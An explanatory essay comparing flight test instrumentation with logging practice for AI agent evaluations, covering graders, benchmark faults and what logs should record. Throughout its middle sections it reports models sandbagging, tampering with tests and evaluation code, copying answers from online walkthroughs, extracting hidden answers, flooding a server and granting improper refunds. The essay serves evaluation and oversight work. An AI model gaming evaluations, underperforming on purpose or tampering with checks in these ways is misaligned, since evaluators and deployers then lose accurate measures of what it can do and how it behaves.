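# Instrumentation for trustworthy evaluations of AI agents

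## How an agent evaluation runs and how a test aircraft is instrumented

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task, lets it act for minutes or days, and scores the result. These scores influence decisions about which models to release, fund and deploy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent benchmarks report only whether each task passed or failed. A pass does not show how the agent achieved it. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code, or it may have copied the fix from the project's version history.

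Telling these cases apart requires a record of the run, and the quality of that record depends on the equipment that makes it. Flight test engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. They call the equipment that collects data about an aircraft during a test "instrumentation", and they design, calibrate and test it before relying on its readings. The equivalent for an agent is the software that records what the model received, what it did and what changed as a result.

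### One run of a coding task

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, keeps the log and applies the grader, which turns the outcome into a score. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The scaffold is not always separate from the rest of the system, because some benchmarks include their own and some model providers build tool calling into their APIs.

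Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a small, illustrative coding task in which the agent must fix a security flaw that lets users log in with the password field empty.

The harness first starts a sandbox, an isolated machine or container, with a copy of the faulty code inside. It then passes the task description to the scaffold. The harness has the task text and its own settings, but it may not have everything the model will read, because the scaffold adds instructions and the model provider may add more. Kirgis and colleagues note that these multiple sources can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

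Next, the scaffold assembles the instructions, the task and a description of the available tools into a message and calls the model with it. The model returns text, often with some reasoning (its chain of thought) and a request to use a tool. Here the request might be to read the files in the authentication folder. The harness can store the message and the reply, but it can't record what the provider's servers did in between.

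A language model can open a file only through a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The scaffold runs the operation in the sandbox and adds the output to the next model call. After reading the files, the agent edits one of them and runs the project's tests. The edit changes a file on disk, and the test command starts processes that may write more files or open network connections. The harness receives only the command and its printed output, so a side effect that prints nothing will go undetected unless something else inspects the disk or the network.

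The loop continues, for anywhere from a few calls to thousands, until the agent declares itself finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. Evaluators should record which of these ended the run, because an agent that ran out of time and one that gave up can receive the same failing score.

The grader then examines the result. In Anthropic's example, two tests check that the system now rejects empty and null passwords. A judge model, a language model that grades or labels other models' work, assesses code quality against a rubric. Other checks run code analysis tools, look for a blocked login in the security log, and confirm that the agent read files, edited one and ran the tests. The example is meant to show the full range of graders, but coding evaluations usually use only unit tests and a quality rubric.

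Some of these checks cover what the agent did and others cover the state it left behind, and their results can differ. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database.

The transcript is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool responses in a run. The log is everything stored about the run, including the transcript, settings, timings, errors, grading and any system records. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is also a source of variation. Anthropic uses "trace" as another word for transcript. In software monitoring, the term has a narrower and more useful meaning. A trace is the tree of operations in a run, and each operation is a span with a start and an end. A tree suits agents that launch sub-agents or work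 on several branches at once, because a single list of messages represents that structure poorly.

One run is rarely enough, because a model's output varies between attempts. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds on all *k* attempts with probability *p*^*k*. An agent with a 75% success rate therefore passes three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A published score normally summarizes many runs, each with its own log.

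### One measurement on a test aircraft

The USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Instrumentation* (1990), a chapter of its course text, works through the same exercise for an aircraft, measuring acceleration along its length. The motion of interest lies between 0 and 5 Hz (cycles per second) and never exceeds 0.4 g in either direction, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The first element is the sensor, or transducer, which converts a physical quantity into a signal, usually a voltage. The accelerometer in this example has a range of ±0.5 g. Beyond ±1 g it saturates, and its output is no longer related to its input. But the structure that holds it vibrates at 30 Hz with an amplitude of 1.5 g. The wires to the amplifier also pick up a 400 Hz hum from the aircraft's power supply, equivalent to another 0.2 g.

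Signal conditioning treats the vibration and the hum at different points. Engineers must reduce the vibration before it reaches the accelerometer, because no later filter can recover the true motion from a saturated sensor. They can use a mechanical filter, a mounting that damps the shaking without distorting the slow motion of interest, but such mountings are difficult to make. The alternative is a sensor with a range of ±2 g, which is somewhat less accurate. The hum enters later, in the wiring, so an electrical filter can remove it.

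The filter has to come before the next stage, sampling, in which the signal is read at regular intervals. At 200 samples per second, a 400 Hz hum completes exactly two cycles between readings. Each reading therefore falls at the same point in the cycle, and the hum looks like a steady acceleration that never took place. This error is called aliasing. A frequency *f* sampled at a rate *f*ₛ appears at |*f* − *n f*ₛ|, where *n* is the whole number that makes the result smallest; here |400 − 2 × 200| = 0. The error can't be detected from the samples alone. In theory the sampling rate must be twice the highest frequency in the signal, but engineers use four to five times that frequency because real filters are imperfect.

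A commutator then samples many sensors in turn and merges the samples into one stream, and an encoder converts each sample into a binary number. A number with *n* bits can represent 2ⁿ levels. The school's example list of measurements specifies a resolution of 0.1% of full scale on most channels (a channel is one stream of recorded data), which requires ten bits, or 1,024 levels.

One of the school's recording systems adds timing pulses to the stream, as well as synchronisation pulses that keep each number in its place in the sequence. If the sensors supply no data, the system inserts filler words, marked to distinguish them from real data. An analyst can then tell whether the sensors stopped supplying data or the recorder failed. Where space and money permit, a backup recorder stores the raw stream before this processing.

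Many test aircraft also send their data to the ground by radio during flight, which is telemetry in the original sense. Engineers can then watch the test and change the flight plan while the aircraft is still in the air. According to the USAF Test Pilot School, these live displays can cut the number of flights in a programme by 30% or more. Crews often record the same data on board as well, because the radio link has a limited range and reflections from the ground or buildings can interrupt reception. For an aircraft at 1,000 feet and a receiving antenna at 10 feet, the line of sight ends at about 80 km.

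Data processing comes last. Engineers first quickly check a few measurements to see whether the test went to plan and the instruments worked, since the next flight depends on it. The full analysis starts by converting voltages back into physical units using the calibrations, which are measured relationships between known inputs and the instrument's output. Every stage of the chain affects the accuracy of the final figure. An overall accuracy of 1% was a very difficult goal for the analog systems of 1990, and the 0.1 or 0.2% that test engineers often requested was hard to reach even with digital ones.

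### The written standards

Test pilots first recorded flight data in pencil on a knee pad. Cameras that photographed the instrument panel came into use around 1930, and magnetic tape around 1950. As the equipment grew more complicated, its users needed written guidance.

NATO's Advisory Group for Aeronautical Research and Development (AGARD) published a four-volume Flight Test Manual between 1954 and 1956, but techniques soon advanced beyond it. According to the preface to Bennett's *Magnetic Recording of Flight Test Data* (1974), AGARD's instrumentation committee received a request in 1968 to update the two volumes on instruments. AGARD dropped one of them, a catalogue, and replaced the other with a series of separate monographs, AGARDograph 160. The introductory volume of the series first appeared in 1974. Its 1994 revision, Borek and Pool's *Basic principles of flight test instrumentation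 engineering, volume 1, issue 2*, treats data collection and data processing as two halves of one system whose designs must match, even where separate groups of specialists build them.

The American standard grew out of the missile ranges. According to Pike's *I R I G, Inter-Range Instrumentation Group* (1960), the ranges' commanders set up the Inter-Range Instrumentation Group (IRIG) in 1952, mainly to exchange information about range instrumentation. The group's name survives in the time codes that ranges stamp on their recordings and in IRIG 106, the telemetry standard. The current text, the Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Standards* (2024), covers transmitters, encoding, digital recorders, data formats and network telemetry. It is meant to ensure that an aircraft equipped for one range can also fly at another. The council keeps revising it. In the 2024 edition, a 1987 method for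 spreading an aircraft's data bus traffic over several tape tracks appears only in an annex, because nobody uses those tape machines any more.

These documents concern test instrumentation, which is designed around the questions a test must answer. The people who need the answers state the test's objectives, and engineers derive from them a list of measurements with the range, accuracy and priority of each. An airliner's crash recorder, by contrast, is carried in case of an accident. Regulations fix a minimum list of what it must store, and on most flights nobody needs to investigate the contents. The two approaches overlap when a test team records every channel on every flight, which adds weight and bulk but leaves data available if an unexpected problem occurs. The team can instead record only the channels that matter for that day's test.

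A bare transcript is more like the crash recorder. It contains the same kinds of entry whatever the evaluator wants to find out, such as whether the agent can repair the login system or whether it tampered with anything along the way.

### How far the comparison goes

The table sets the two chains side by side. The matches are approximate, particularly in the middle rows.

| Stage | Test aircraft | Agent evaluation |
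|---|---|---|
| Under test | Aircraft on a planned flight | Model and scaffold on a set task |
| Sensor | Transducer | Code that copies messages, tool calls and system events |
| Conditioning | Filters and amplifiers | Trimming and reformatting of output |
| Sampling | Readings at fixed intervals | Usually one entry per event |
| Encoding | Binary numbers with timing pulses | Structured text with identifiers and times |
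| Storage and link | Onboard recorder, radio to the ground | Log file, sometimes a live feed |
| Processing | Calibration, then computation | Grader, then analysis of the log |

Agent evaluations and test aircraft are most alike in how they lose information. If an accelerometer saturates, even a good recorder cannot recover the true reading. If the harness stores only the first few lines of a long tool response, no later analysis can restore the rest. In both cases the information is lost before it is recorded, and the final record can still look normal.

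Aircraft already contain many sensors for their own operation, and test engineers often tap these instead of fitting new ones, using isolating circuits so that the test equipment cannot interfere with the safety of the flight. An agent's transcript is similar, because it consists of messages that the scaffold needed anyway to operate the agent. A monitor that watches the sandbox's disk for changes is closer to an added sensor, and it can record events that the messages leave out.

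The instruments also need testing in both fields. The USAF Test Pilot School warns that people often underestimate this phase, which in some programmes has taken as long as designing and developing the instrumentation combined.

However, an agent may be able to read its test instruments and write to its recorder, which an aircraft cannot do. Flight test engineers require "finesse", meaning that a transducer's effect on the physical process it measures must be small compared with the total error they can accept. They can estimate that physical effect, but an agent can also react to the meaning of what it finds. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". They also cite agents that modified evaluation code so that it reported success however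 they performed. Flight test instruments do not have to withstand tampering by the aircraft, so flight test practice offers little help with this problem, and evaluators have to look to computer security instead.

The quantities being measured also differ. Acceleration is continuous, and once a filter has limited its frequencies, the sampling theorem gives how many readings per second are needed to capture it. Most events in an agent's run are discrete. If a monitor lists the files in the sandbox once a minute, an agent can create a file, use it and delete it between two listings, and nobody could infer from those listings that the file existed. Text is easier to record accurately, though, because a tool call in the log can match the original character for character, whereas a voltage reading always has some error.

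Finally, a flight test sensor has known error bounds. The school's specimen list gives an accuracy for every continuous measurement, typically ±1% of full scale, and calibration can show whether a particular instrument meets it. Graders seldom have a stated accuracy. Anthropic says judge models are non-deterministic and need calibration against human graders, and graders made of ordinary code can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the performance of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on acceptable answers understated the performance of Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, by 17%. Correcting these scores doesn't establish how large another grader's error could be.

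## Choosing what to record from the claim being tested

Flight test engineers decide what to measure, and how accurately, before they choose any equipment. Evaluators can work in the same order by first stating the claim a score has to support, then identifying the records they would need to find out if that claim is wrong.

### The measurements list

Engineers derive a list of measurements from a test's objectives. For each quantity, the USAF Test Pilot School asks for the range, accuracy, resolution, and frequency response (the fastest change the channel has to follow). Each entry also gives the sensor's location, the conditions there, and any other measurements that must line up with it in time.

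On the school's specimen list, airspeed needs a frequency response of 1 Hz, while pitch rate, which is how fast the nose rises or falls, needs 20 Hz. At four to five samples per cycle, airspeed needs about five readings a second and pitch rate up to 100. An engineer who recorded both at the same rate would either waste capacity on airspeed or miss rapid pitching.

The list also ranks its entries. The specimen marks 21 of its 24 measurements as primary. The three secondary ones include rate of climb, which engineers can calculate from altitude. Another field, "flight importance", records how much the flight depends on the measurement. Test teams commonly turn such rankings into a go/no-go list. If a measurement on that list isn't working before take-off, they cancel the flight, because it could not answer the question without that measurement.

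The instrumentation engineer then challenges the list. Accuracy probably affects the cost most, and a small change to a range may let the team use a sensor already in stock. The test engineer can still insist on a measurement, though this is sometimes very expensive.

### From claims to channels

In an agent evaluation, the claim takes the place of the test objective. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs, the first of which is to choose the claim. They read hundreds of public agent logs and compared the problems they found with published reports from evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute. The problems fell into three groups, each of which threatens a different claim.

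Threats to internal validity make the score an unreliable measure of the agent's capability, for example when an agent copies the answer. When external validity is threatened, capability on the benchmark is an unreliable guide to usefulness in practice. Kirgis and colleagues use the category of safety evaluation for cases in which a capable agent does something harmful or costly that the score does not reflect.

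The table applies the flight test method to these claims. Its last column is a go/no-go list for the evaluator.

| Claim | Channels needed | Do not start without |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the task | Instructions and rules; tool calls and responses; files and web pages read; final state; grading record | Instructions, tool calls and responses, grading record |
| It would do the task in use | The same, plus scaffold and settings; limits on time and tokens; what ended the run; users' messages; the finished work | Scaffold, limits, the finished work |
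| It does the task safely | Every action that changes something, including in failed runs; policies in force; users' confirmations; chain of thought | Actions that change something, policies in force |

The boundary between the first two rows depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a token limit (a cap on how much text the model may process) stops an agent partway through a simulated cyberattack. If the benchmark is meant to measure general hacking ability, the limit makes the score a poor measure of it. If it is meant to measure how that model performs under that limit, the score is correct, but it may not predict what the model would do with a higher limit.

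The other columns of a measurements list also apply to agents. An agent channel's range is the longest message or file it can hold, and its rate depends on whether the harness records every event or only some. A copied message is either complete or not, but a label such as "cheated" has an error rate. The claim determines which errors matter most. If an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, false alarms do little harm because deletions are rare and a person can check each reported one, but a missed deletion is much worse. If the evaluator wants to know whether some habit makes agents more successful, both kinds of error can bias the answer.

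### Scores that were too high

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its old logs for misleading successes. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model knew it was cheating, since the score is misleading either way. CAISI ran judge models over the logs, and people checked each successful case the judges found.

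Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string called a flag. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one case in which o3 did. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the command line, searched them for text formatted like a flag, and submitted what it found.

SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix past bugs in open-source software, so the fix usually exists in a later version of the code. OpenAI's o3 passed two of the 498 tasks after looking up that later version, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests. In one of those five, a check in the program was failing under certain conditions, and o4-mini disabled the check.

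Git, which tracks changes to a project's code, records each saved change as a commit. SWE-bench users discovered that agents could read commits made after a bug was reported, which might include the fix. CAISI checked its own logs for this and found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had read later commits, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. The logs therefore show that the loophole existed, but not that it raised any of CAISI's scores.

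Hamin and Edelman report the highest rate of cheating, 4.8% of logs, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack a server through a specified vulnerability. The grader checks only for the effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive, and several models produced the effect without using the vulnerability. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. On the other two benchmarks, each type of cheating accounted for between 0.1% and 0.3% of logs. These rates are lower bounds because the judges may have missed cases.

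They also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and cheating has since had a much larger effect on at least one result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

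METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It calculated three versions for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
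| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Choosing between them depends on finding the cheating runs, which requires a record of how the agent reached each result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR launches six runs per task and flags suspicious ones with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs before changing any scores.

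### Scores that were too low

Other errors make agents look less capable than they are. According to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations. Some of these errors reflect real weaknesses in the agent, but others come from the environment. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Tool responses help separate the two causes because they include the error messages the agent received.

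Refusals can also lower a score. The UK AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models on a cybersecurity evaluation because some declined the task and others stopped engaging without giving a reason. The grader marked both as failures. An evaluator who saw only the score might have concluded that the models lacked the technical skill.

The two scoring errors mentioned earlier, worth 16% on HCAST and 17% on CORE-Bench, are not documented in equal detail. Kirgis and colleagues take the HCAST figure from a social media post by METR. Similar problems affected other METR tasks. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks from a suite of 170 and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was easy to cheat on (METR, 2026).

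The fullest account of the CORE-Bench error is a December 2025 post by Sayash Kapoor, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The benchmark's creators ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the whole understatement to strict intervals, but Kapoor also describes vaguely worded tasks on which the grader rejected valid interpretations.

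The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that had become impossible because it relied on a dataset that had gone offline. Opus 4.5's score rose 17 percentage points, from 78% to 95%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows both the automatic and the corrected score.

These faults were hard to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. A wrongly rejected answer matters more when the agent gets nearly everything else right. Stronger agents also found correct methods that the benchmark's creators had not expected, and the automatic grader marked some of them wrong.

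### What to keep from the grader

Repairs like this depend on the grading record: the grader's input, rubric and decision.

The input is exactly what the grader received, which may differ from what the agent produced if the harness cut or converted it. The rubric is the standard the grader applied, such as an answer key, a set of tests or instructions to a judge model. The decision is the mark and any explanation. An evaluator who has all three can distinguish a wrong answer from a correct number that the grader rejected over a rounding difference because the accepted interval was too narrow. The mark alone doesn't show which of these happened.

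Rerunning the grader later is not a reliable substitute, because judge models are inconsistent and the correct answer can change, particularly on live websites. More than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web search benchmark, changed in some way within a year.

The grading record also helps people and models who review transcripts for cheating. The system in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* gives each judge model the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. CAISI added the score because the judges had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. The judges had also mistaken legitimate solutions for shortcuts, particularly in hacking puzzles, where designers hide flags in many ways. Giving them the intended solution made them considerably more reliable.

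### A worked case: τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues test their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. The agent acts as an airline customer service representative. It talks to a customer simulated by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The study covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 tasks.

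The benchmark measures reliability with a statistic called pass^*k*, the chance (*p*^*k* in the earlier example) that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. For *T* tasks, the study uses:

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) × Σ [C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*nᵢ*, *k*)]

Here *nᵢ* is the number of runs on task *i*, *cᵢ* is the number that succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The sum is over all tasks.

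Take three invented tasks with five runs each:

| Task | Successful runs | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 10/10 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 73% | 57% | 33% |

For task B, there are ten ways to choose two runs from five, and six of those pairs contain only successes, which gives 0.6. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, and this shortcut overestimates the true value on average. In the last column, *k* equals the number of runs, so one failure reduces the task's contribution to zero, even if the simulated customer or the grader caused it.

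To find faulty tasks, the researchers first looked for those where the agents' combined success rate was below 5%, and those where more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these patterns to write a rubric for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges read failed runs along with the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked each task by hand. This was necessary because one judge had flagged 35 tasks and the other 33, but the manual review confirmed only 25.

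The faults fell into several types, and each was found by comparing different records. The table lists two grading errors separately, although the study groups them with the database faults.

| Fault | Tasks | Example | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids | Policy and answer key |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight | Customer's instructions and conversation |
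| Database or tool error | 6 | A date of birth in the key differs from the one the tool returns | Tool responses and answer key |
| Grading error | 2 | A data type error causes the grader to reject correct actions | Agent's actions, answer key and grader's decision |

A log of the agent's messages and tool calls alone would have exposed few of these faults, because finding most of them requires the answer key, which the agent never sees.

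Across the 13 models, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the faulty ones were removed. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%, which means the agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row.

Part of this increase follows from the method. The researchers began by looking for tasks with very low scores, and removing low-scoring tasks always raises an average. The result is convincing only to the extent that those tasks were faulty. The manual checks support this, as does a separate review by researchers at Amazon, who flagged 24 tasks. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both found faulty. Because they differed on the other nine, the corrected score would change somewhat with another reviewer, but both reviews found faults in about half of the benchmark.

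### Correct answers that would fail in use

Even on sound tasks, two agents with the same score may behave differently with real customers. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and used a judge model to find the runs in which the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Pass^5 does not show this difference because all failures count the same, whether the agent gave away money or failed to finish. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison also requires a record of the customer's messages and the agent's actions in order, because a violation counts only if it comes after the customer's pressure.

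Software that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026) recruited maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 had written for SWE-bench Verified, along with the original human patches for comparison. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the patches that passed. Many objections concerned readability, code quality or the project's own standards. Newer models may write better patches, but the log has to contain the patches as well as the test results for anyone to check that.

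The scaffold can affect a score more than the grader does. Before any regrading on CORE-Bench, Kapoor's team measured Opus 4.5 at 42% with the standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code. A score from one scaffold is weak evidence about another, and Kapoor notes that most published results don't state which scaffold the evaluator used.

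Limits on the run have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of simulated cyberattacks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. An evaluation that stops much earlier may underestimate what an attacker who uses more tokens could do.

For claims about safety, failed runs matter as much as successful ones. One coding agent may fail because of a syntax error and another because it deleted a branch of the project, but both score zero. In customer service tests, agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. CAISI found that five models had edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified at least once. The harness restores those files before grading, so the edits never raised a score. An evaluator interested only in capability could ignore them, but someone deciding whether to give the agent access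 to a company's code would need to know about them.

### Objections to looking beyond outcomes

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to their position. One is that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks, because if a task has no loopholes and its grader works, a pass means what it appears to mean and nobody has to read the log.

Better design prevents a lot of cheating. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a harness that deletes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. The harness also blocks network access, except to approved sources of software packages. Restricting network access can also block legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

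Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers cannot anticipate every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Experience with carefully built benchmarks supports them. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for bad tasks, but R&D World reports that OpenAI retired it in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. METR revised its own suite in January 2026, partly to remove tasks that were easy to cheat on, and five months later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a score. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

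Designers also use logs to learn what to fix. CAISI changed its rules on internet access after reading in the logs how its agents had used that access. SWE-bench publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, so other people could assess how much the git loophole had affected earlier results.

Another objection is that only outcomes matter. On this view, an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has shown a kind of ability, and evaluators have no reason to dictate its method. Separate tests could cover safety. Kirgis and colleagues concede that looking up an answer takes some skill, but reply that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so the evaluator needs to know whether the agent would still succeed in a different setting.

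When an agent succeeds through a shortcut, the value of the result depends largely on whether the shortcut would exist in practice. A programmer fixing a new bug cannot copy next month's fix, so a success that relied on one is weak evidence that the agent can fix new bugs. The CVE-Bench crashes are harder to classify, because a real attacker can also flood a server and the server did stop responding. They support a claim that the agent can disable a server, but not that it can exploit the specified vulnerability.

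The objection is strongest where the outcome alone can establish the claim. If a proof checker accepts a formal proof of the right statement, the proof is valid however the agent found it. But a claim that the agent found the proof without help still requires a record of what it read. Some safety claims can't rest on outcomes at all. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of o3 considering whether to underperform on a test and then answering honestly. A model that never considered underperforming would give the same answer.

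The remaining objection is practical. Analyzing long transcripts requires judge models and complicated rubrics. These can be wrong in the same ways as the original grader, so someone has to evaluate the judges too. Reading millions of tokens several times is also expensive, and the money could pay for more runs or tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues answer that a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent reader, because looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their results only partly support this. The model judges found at least 92% of the faulty tasks, but about three in ten of the tasks they flagged were sound. They were useful for narrowing the search but would have been poor at making the final decision. CAISI and METR also have people check what the models flag, and METR's whole process typically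 takes at least one to two weeks.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a small set of logs closely yields more information than paying for additional runs. This is clearly true when the fault is in the task. More runs reduce the random error in a score, but they would not have corrected the score on τ-Bench Airline, because a grader that rejects a correct cancellation once will reject it every time.

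## Recording what the model received, produced and reasoned

Reading a log closely helps only if the log contains what the model received. Many logs contain only a chat-style transcript, which is easy to read but leaves out some of what passed between the scaffold and the model.

A language model has no memory between calls. At each step, the scaffold sends a request containing all the information the model will have about the run so far, and the model returns a response. The basic record is therefore a series of request-and-response pairs, saved exactly as sent and received. The safest place to copy them is the last point before the request goes to the provider, because a copy made earlier in the scaffold can miss changes made by later code.

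### The request and the response

| Item | What to store | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled prompt | Every message in order, including system instructions | Conflicting instructions |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and argument formats | A tool the agent never had |
| Settings | Model name, reasoning level, token limits | A limit that cut the reply short |
| Changes to context | Messages removed, and any summary that replaced them | The reason for a later action |
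| Response | Text, reasoning, tool requests and encoded fields | Data needed to continue the run |
| Stop reason | Why the model stopped writing | A truncated or blocked reply |
| Failed calls and retries | Every attempt and its error | Bad output that the scaffold discarded |
| Sub-agent calls | Their own requests and responses, linked to the parent call | Work outside the main conversation |

The instructions that the benchmark, scaffold and provider add to a prompt sometimes conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which instructions about when to decline to answer conflicted with the scaffold's prompts and reduced accuracy. An evaluator who read only the benchmark's task description would mistakenly attribute the lower accuracy to the agent.

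The provider's servers convert the messages and tool definitions into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and may add instructions. Evaluators who run a downloadable model on their own machines can save the final sequence. With a commercial service, the harness does not receive this sequence, so the log should mark it as unknown. Otherwise, someone might later mistake the saved request for the model's full input.

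Retries can make an agent look more reliable than it is if the transcript keeps only the successful try. Suppose a model produces a usable tool request 70% of the time and the scaffold allows three independent tries. The transcript will then show a usable request and no failures at 97% of steps (1 − 0.3³). Omitting the stop reason can cause the opposite error, because a reply that reaches its token limit may break off in the middle of a tool request, which looks as if the model can't write one.

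Sub-agents usually receive a short brief from the main agent and return a short report. If the log holds only the brief and the report, a reviewer can't check whether the report is true.

Saving every request in full takes a lot of space, because each request repeats most of the previous one. A run of 1,000 steps that adds 500 tokens per step contains 500,000 tokens of distinct text, but its requests add up to about 250 million. Logging software can avoid this by storing each message once and recording each request as an ordered list of message identifiers.

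### How a missing summary changes the story

Long runs produce more text than a model can accept at once. Some scaffolds drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the summary replaces the older messages.

In a hypothetical run, the agent repairing a login system reads a developer's note at step 12. The note explains that sessions.db holds only test logins and that old entries make the tests pass when they shouldn't. At step 60 the scaffold compacts the context, and the summary includes an instruction to delete sessions.db before testing. At step 61 the agent deletes the file and runs the tests.

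Suppose the saved transcript contains the task description and the messages from step 61 onwards, but not the summary. The agent then appears to start by deleting a database of users' sessions for no reason, and a judge model looking for destructive actions would probably flag it. Anyone who reads the request sent to the model at step 61, which includes the summary, can see that the deletion was routine.

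The log needs both the summary and the messages it replaced. The note may have referred to a copy of sessions.db in a temporary folder, and the summary may have left out the folder. The agent would then have deleted the wrong file because of a compaction error, which a reviewer could discover only by comparing the summary with the original messages.

Compaction can also change what a model writes about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines runs in which the company's models attacked real systems during misconfigured hacking tests. Anthropic paused one Claude Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell from 5–25% to almost zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. Without a record of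 the compactions, these shifts would seem spontaneous.

### Can the run be resumed from any step?

An evaluator can test whether the log is complete by using it alone to resume the run from several steps. These should include a step just after a compaction, one after a failed call and one inside a sub-agent. At each step, the evaluator rebuilds the request, checks it against a fingerprint of the original, restores the sandbox, and lets the agent continue.

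The continuation will rarely match the original word for word, because a model's output varies, but the input should match exactly. If the rebuilt request differs from the original, the log has lost or reordered something. If the agent's next command fails because a file from step 20 is missing, the log lacks the state of the environment.

The provider may also reject the request. Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini models describes "thought signatures", encoded data about the model's reasoning that the scaffold must send back with later requests. If they are missing, the service returns an error, even at the lowest reasoning level. The signatures aren't human-readable, so a harness that saves only readable text will discard them.

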